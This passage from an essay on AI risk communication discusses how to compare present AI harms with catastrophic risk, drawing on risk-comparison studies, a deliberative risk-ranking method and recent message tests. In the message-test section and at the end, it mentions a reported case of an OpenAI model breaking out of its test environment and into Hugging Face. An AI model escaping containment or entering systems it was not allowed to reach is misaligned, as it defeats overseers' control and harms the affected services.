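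Another experiment gives reason for modest expectations. Participants read that a source of drinking water contained an industrial chemical at just above or just below the official standard, and that treatment then brought it to either just below the standard or half of it. Johnson reports that people were highly concerned in every version and that their answers didn't vary. About half of the people surveyed near factories doubted that the government would set such standards properly.

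That's a problem for a company that wants to reassure its neighbours. It matters less to someone who warns about AI, who usually isn't trying to calm anyone. Such comparisons can still mislead. If a police force halves the rate of wrongful arrests per search but runs three times as many searches, wrongful arrests rise by half.

When two different dangers really do compete, it usually helps to compare what could be done about each. Suppose a regulator can hire 20 more inspectors, and has these estimates:

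- Ten inspectors who check benefits software would prevent 900 wrongful cut-offs a year. Another ten would prevent only 100 more, because the first ten would start with the worst systems.
- Ten inspectors who test new AI models would reduce the yearly chance of a disaster that kills a million people from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 20,000. That saves 50 lives a year on average. Another ten would save one more.

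Most people would assign ten inspectors to each danger, including people who think the disaster is by far the larger one. If the regulator had asked only which danger was worse, it might have assigned all 20 to one danger.

This also treats both groups of victims more respectfully, since nobody has to say which group matters more. The evidence that it would offend people less is indirect. People in Branden Johnson's focus groups welcomed comparisons that would help them make their own decisions. People are also less outraged by a choice between two lives than by a choice between a life and money, at least if the person choosing seems to find the choice hard.

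The 1988 manual also warns against leaving out alternatives that carry less risk than the one you favour. In this example, the regulator could perhaps make AI companies pay for the model tests, freeing all 20 inspectors to check benefits software.

### Concern, self-interest and objections

In the donor studies, people rated donors who calculated and showed empathy as almost as moral as those who only showed empathy. That suggests a speaker should express concern for both groups of victims, but actions may matter more than words. *Agency Communication, Community Outrage, and Perception of Risk* (Sandman, Miller and colleagues, 1993) describes three experiments in which people read invented news stories about an agency that either responded to citizens' concerns or didn't. In the first two, readers saw more risk when the story described public meetings full of distrust and controversy, although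 the information about the risk was the same. The angry citizens in those stories may have influenced readers as much as the agency's behaviour did.

For an AI company, responding might mean fixing a biased product before giving a speech about superintelligence. Johnson thought a "sincere and redeemable promise" to keep reducing a risk might build more trust than comparisons alone. Unlike a promise to take bias seriously, a promise to publish every confirmed wrongful benefit decision within 30 days is redeemable, because anyone can check whether the company kept it.

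A speaker with something to gain should say so. The manual advised companies to admit their stake and to point people to independent checks, including assessments by opponents. There is a little evidence that such candour can help. Wald (2023) found that people thought speakers with low credibility were warmer if they gave a disclaimer about their credibility before promoting themselves. Speakers whom people already saw as credible gained nothing. An AI executive might therefore benefit more from admitting a stake than a trusted academic would, but the study was about self-promotion, and admitting a stake doesn't remove it.

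Answering the expected objection first has better support, because it protected the asbestos company's comparison from later criticism. Johnson recommends it to officials, but says they should refute criticisms only "where appropriate and accurate". The company's expert had dismissed the criticisms as wrong, irrelevant or inevitable. A more honest speaker would sometimes have to concede one, for example, "Nobody can calculate the chance of extinction from past cases, and my figure is a judgment." The experiment doesn't show whether conceding a criticism protects a comparison as well as dismissing it does.

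### The measure and the moment

"Bigger risk" can mean a higher chance of extinction, more expected deaths, or more people harmed this year. Sandman (2004), in *How to Do Risk Comparisons*, notes that risks vary in how dangerous they are to each person right now, how dangerous they are in other ways (such as wrecking an economy or becoming devastating later), and how upsetting they are. Comparisons normally cover only one of these. Faulty benefits software is the greater danger right now, but a future AI takeover could be far more devastating.

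Speakers can avoid a lot of confusion by replacing "bigger" with the measure they mean. They can also use more than one measure. In one asbestos experiment, this made jurors react more negatively, which might discourage a company but shouldn't deter someone who wants people to take AI's harms seriously.

The evidence for waiting comes from episodes like Neil deGrasse Tyson's tweet, not from experiments. It's still good advice, because delaying a general point about risk by a week does little harm. If a reporter asks a safety researcher about a teenager who died after long conversations with a chatbot, the researcher should talk about that death and how the company could have prevented it. Sometimes waiting isn't possible, as when a legislature votes on a budget the day after a flood. A speaker who has to compare risks that day can at least explain why the comparison can't wait.

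### Letting people rank the risks themselves

All of these remedies assume that an expert does the comparing and the public listens. In the 1990s, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University began developing a way for other people to do the ranking. Florig, Morgan and colleagues (2001), in *A Deliberative Method for Ranking Risks (I)*, pointed out that most earlier exercises hadn't made it easy to compare risks on everything that mattered, and that nobody had assessed whether the resulting rankings were valid or reproducible. Their method works roughly like this:

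1. The organisers choose the risks. Past studies have used between 6 and 14, because more than that confuses people.
2. They choose the attributes on which to describe every risk. These include average deaths per year and the most deaths in a single event, but also such things as psychological damage and whether people can control their exposure.
3. They write a summary sheet of about four pages on each risk, with the same table of attributes at the front.
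4. Participants read the sheets, and each person ranks the risks using their own judgment.
5. Participants then rank the attributes by importance, and the organisers use the answers to calculate a second ranking of the risks. Each person looks at where their two rankings disagree and thinks about why.
6. The group discusses the risks and agrees on a ranking.
7. Each person gives a final ranking, which can differ from the group's.

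In step 5, people may find that their list doesn't match what they say matters most to them. Someone who says that deaths matter most might have put a danger that kills almost nobody at the top. They can change the list, or they can decide that something besides deaths matters to them more than they had realised.

In an early test of the method, 218 risk managers ranked the health and safety risks at a fictitious middle school. Their two kinds of ranking were reasonably consistent, and the managers were highly satisfied with how their groups reached decisions. In *Ecological Risk Ranking* (2004), Willis, DeKay and colleagues included damage to nature among the risks and had 23 laypeople rank ten hazards in a fictional Midwestern county. *Evaluating an analytic-deliberative method for ranking environmental risks* (2010) describes a trial with five groups in China. *Augmenting the Deliberative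 Method for Ranking Risks* explains how the US Department of Homeland Security adapted the method to rank real threats at the country's borders.

A trial in autumn 2012 resembles the AI problem more closely, because it mixed common disasters with a catastrophe that has never happened. Over five or six hours, 26 members of the public in three workshops ranked ten hazards, including hurricanes, pandemic flu, cyber-attacks and a nuclear bomb set off by terrorists. The researchers measured agreement by the average correlation between two people's rankings, where 1 means everyone gave the same ranking.

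| Workshop | Agreement at the start | Agreement at the end |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.29 | 0.77 |
| Second | 0.44 | 0.54 |
| Third | 0.15 | 0.54 |

The rise in the second workshop was small enough to be due to chance. On scales from 0 to 6, participants gave an average of 4.8 for satisfaction with their group's ranking and 5.2 for how well the group had considered different points of view. The researchers thought people agreed more because they had learned more. Group pressure may explain some of the increase in agreement, since people's final rankings were closer to the group's ranking than to their own first attempts.

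The groups never agreed about the nuclear bomb. One ranked it first and another sixth, mainly because participants disagreed about how likely it was. Extinction from AI would probably divide people at least as much. But the method would help show whether two people disagree about the probability or about how much weight to give an unlikely catastrophe, which is often hard to tell in public arguments about AI.

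Someone could use the method to rank AI's dangers and invite people whom AI systems have already harmed, such as those who lost benefits or spent a night in a cell because of a software error. These people should also help with the first two steps, because whoever picks the risks and attributes has a lot of influence over the result. The 2012 workshops used 17 attributes, and none covered how unfairly a harm falls on different groups. The facilitator also reminded participants to think about the nation as a whole instead of their own exposure, which is close to what Robert Bullard disliked about national averages.

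The tests don't show how people who didn't take part would react. Participants were happy with rankings they had spent hours producing, but a woman who reads in a newspaper that 26 strangers ranked wrongful arrests ninth out of ten might be no happier than if an expert had chosen the ranking.

### Messages that join present and future harms

Campaigners have begun to test which AI harms move people. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports a test in which 1,063 Americans compared 18 short messages in October 2025. Three messages covered each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In each of 15 rounds, people saw four messages and picked the most and least compelling.

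Messages about jobs did best on average, followed by those about children, which were also the most consistent. Existential risk came last overall and was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, but adults aged 18 to 24 put it fourth. In focus groups, though, people who worried about their jobs rarely saw the problem as political and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

This way of testing shows which message people prefer, but not how much they care. Someone who would sign a petition about every theme and someone who would sign none could give the same answers. It also makes people choose between harms, so it can't show whether a message about two of them would work better than a message about one.

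Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes research on a message that combined AI's present harms with its catastrophic risks. In July and August 2026, the firm played scripts to groups of conservative and liberal men and women, who turned dials to show their reactions as they listened. The message began with present problems such as lost jobs and harm to children, moved on to catastrophic risks, and ended with six policies, including government testing of AI systems and mandatory incident reporting.

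In the first round, the script supported its warnings of catastrophe by citing Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. For the second round, Engagious replaced these citations with the story of the OpenAI model that broke out of its test environment and broke into Hugging Face. Most participants hadn't heard about it, and many were horrified. Engagious concluded that the story made catastrophic risk seem real instead of far-fetched.

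The story probably helped, but it wasn't the only change. The second script also admitted that AI risk sounds like science fiction, and it replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber with the claim that it dehumanises them. The company doesn't say how many people took part, and focus groups are usually small.

Participants in the first round also supported all six policies whether or not they were worried about catastrophe, and this result may be more useful. Campaigners for compulsory incident reporting can therefore appeal to people who fear extinction and to people who fear faulty benefits software without asking either group to agree that the other's problem is larger.

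None of this shows that people would do anything about AI after hearing the message. Manifund's *How to mobilize people on AI risk* describes a plan by Social Change Lab, a British research organisation, to test how hearing about different AI harms affects people's intentions and their actions, such as signing a petition. Safe to Say's *Every recommendation has been stress-tested. Here's how* mentions a British trial that the same organisation ran with 3,467 people in March 2026. It summarises the trial's critical finding as "salience ≠ mobilization", meaning that making a harm prominent in people's minds isn't the same as getting them to act.

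### Two sentences rewritten

Nobody has tested the following rewrites, and they may work less well than they look.

In his reply to Tapper, Hinton said that Gebru's ideas "aren't as existentially serious" as the idea of machines taking over. He could have said:

> "I hadn't dealt with Timnit Gebru at Google, and colleagues I trusted disagreed about what had happened, so I didn't comment. Bias and discrimination are hurting people now, and companies urgently need to fix them. I left Google to warn about another danger, that machines could become more intelligent than us and take over."

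This version answers Tapper's question first. It drops the ranking, because nobody in the studio had to choose between the two dangers, and it drops "existentially", which Hinton and Meredith Whittaker understood differently. Its first two sentences are close to what Hinton later told *Rolling Stone*, so he could say them sincerely. Whittaker could still say that he should have spoken up for Gebru. If he believed it, he could add "I should have supported her".

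Tapper might then have asked which danger was worse. Hinton could have replied, "If you mean which could kill everyone, it's machines taking over. That's a separate question from whether Google treated her fairly."

The other sentence is "AI is a greater risk than climate change." Suppose a campaigner wants to say this to a committee that is dividing up a science budget. A better version might be:

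> "I think AI is more likely than climate change to kill everyone this century, though nobody can measure either chance precisely. Climate change is already killing people, and it will kill many more. I'm asking for £5 million from the computing budget to test whether companies can contain their models. My organisation would do some of that work, so please have someone independent check our case."

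The campaigner has replaced "greater" with "more likely to kill everyone", which is what they meant. They mention climate victims in a separate sentence and don't follow it with a "but" that would weaken it. They also say where the money would come from, which Bill Gates left unclear in parts of his memo. Finally, they admit that they have a stake in the decision.

The measure belongs in the first sentence, not a later explanation, because a journalist may quote only the first sentence. Safe to Say simulates how a message changes as people repeat it, and in its example the specific facts are gone by the third retelling. The simulation uses models of audiences instead of real people, but newspapers did drop Hinton's "might".

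*Is This a Good Risk Comparison?* (Sandman, 1993) lists nine questions for communicators to ask themselves. One is whether they would find the comparison useful or irritating if they were hearing it. A committee member might find the new version useful, while someone whose house has just flooded might find it irritating. Sandman also asks whether speakers are trying to make the size of a risk clear or to "show up" their opponents, and suggests checking whether they ever compare the risk with smaller ones. People who warn about AI can ask the reverse, whether they ever mention a way in which another danger is worse. The new version does this by including the point that climate change is already killing people.

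If the committee isn't choosing between AI and climate change at all, the campaigner should leave climate change out.

### When the wording isn't the problem

Softer wording can hide how a speaker ranks risks. A foundation could say that present and future harms both matter, then give 95% of its money to research on extinction. People who work on present harms would have more reason to be angry than if the foundation had announced its ranking, because then they could have argued against it. A speaker whose ranking will move money or staff should state the ranking and how much of each it will move.

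Messages that combine present and future harms raise a similar worry. Engagious wanted to begin with people's current concerns and then "harness that credibility" to introduce catastrophic risks. Trippenbach and colleagues start from the risk of catastrophe, including extinction, and recommend campaigning on jobs and children partly to create demand for policies that reduce AI's risks. They clearly think chatbots can harm children, but they also write that the idea of a child's suicide after conversations with an AI strikes "an emotional note of rare, shrill purity". A parent who has lost a child that way could reasonably feel that campaigners were using the death to sell something else. That complaint would be much weaker if the campaign also fought for rules to make chatbots safer for children.

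Many critics object to priorities and power, which better wording doesn't change. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* looked at the 31.2% of respondents who disagreed with the 2023 statement on extinction. The most common theme in their reasons, by a wide margin, was that other priorities were more important. The statement hadn't called any other danger small, so more tactful wording would probably not have won many of them over.

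Critics in AI ethics often object to who sets the agenda. In *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) summarise the criticism that AI safety grew out of a few like-minded movements, excluded people outside them and sidelined complex effects on society, though they add that the field has since broadened. In their survey of 93 researchers who work on AI safety or ethics, those with technical specialisms tended to collaborate less across disciplines and to place less value on research with human participants, such as interviews. Such research is one of the main ways to learn how a wrongful arrest or a lost benefit affects someone's life. If technical researchers decide what counts as evidence, some present harms may look small partly because few people have studied them.

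People in AI safety can answer this objection only by sharing some of the decisions. They could give people harmed by AI systems seats on the panels that award grants, or run a deliberative ranking and commit in advance to publicly explaining any departure from its result. They could also campaign for laws that protect employees who report problems, which would help someone in Timnit Gebru's position as well as someone who discovers that a model has escaped its test environment.
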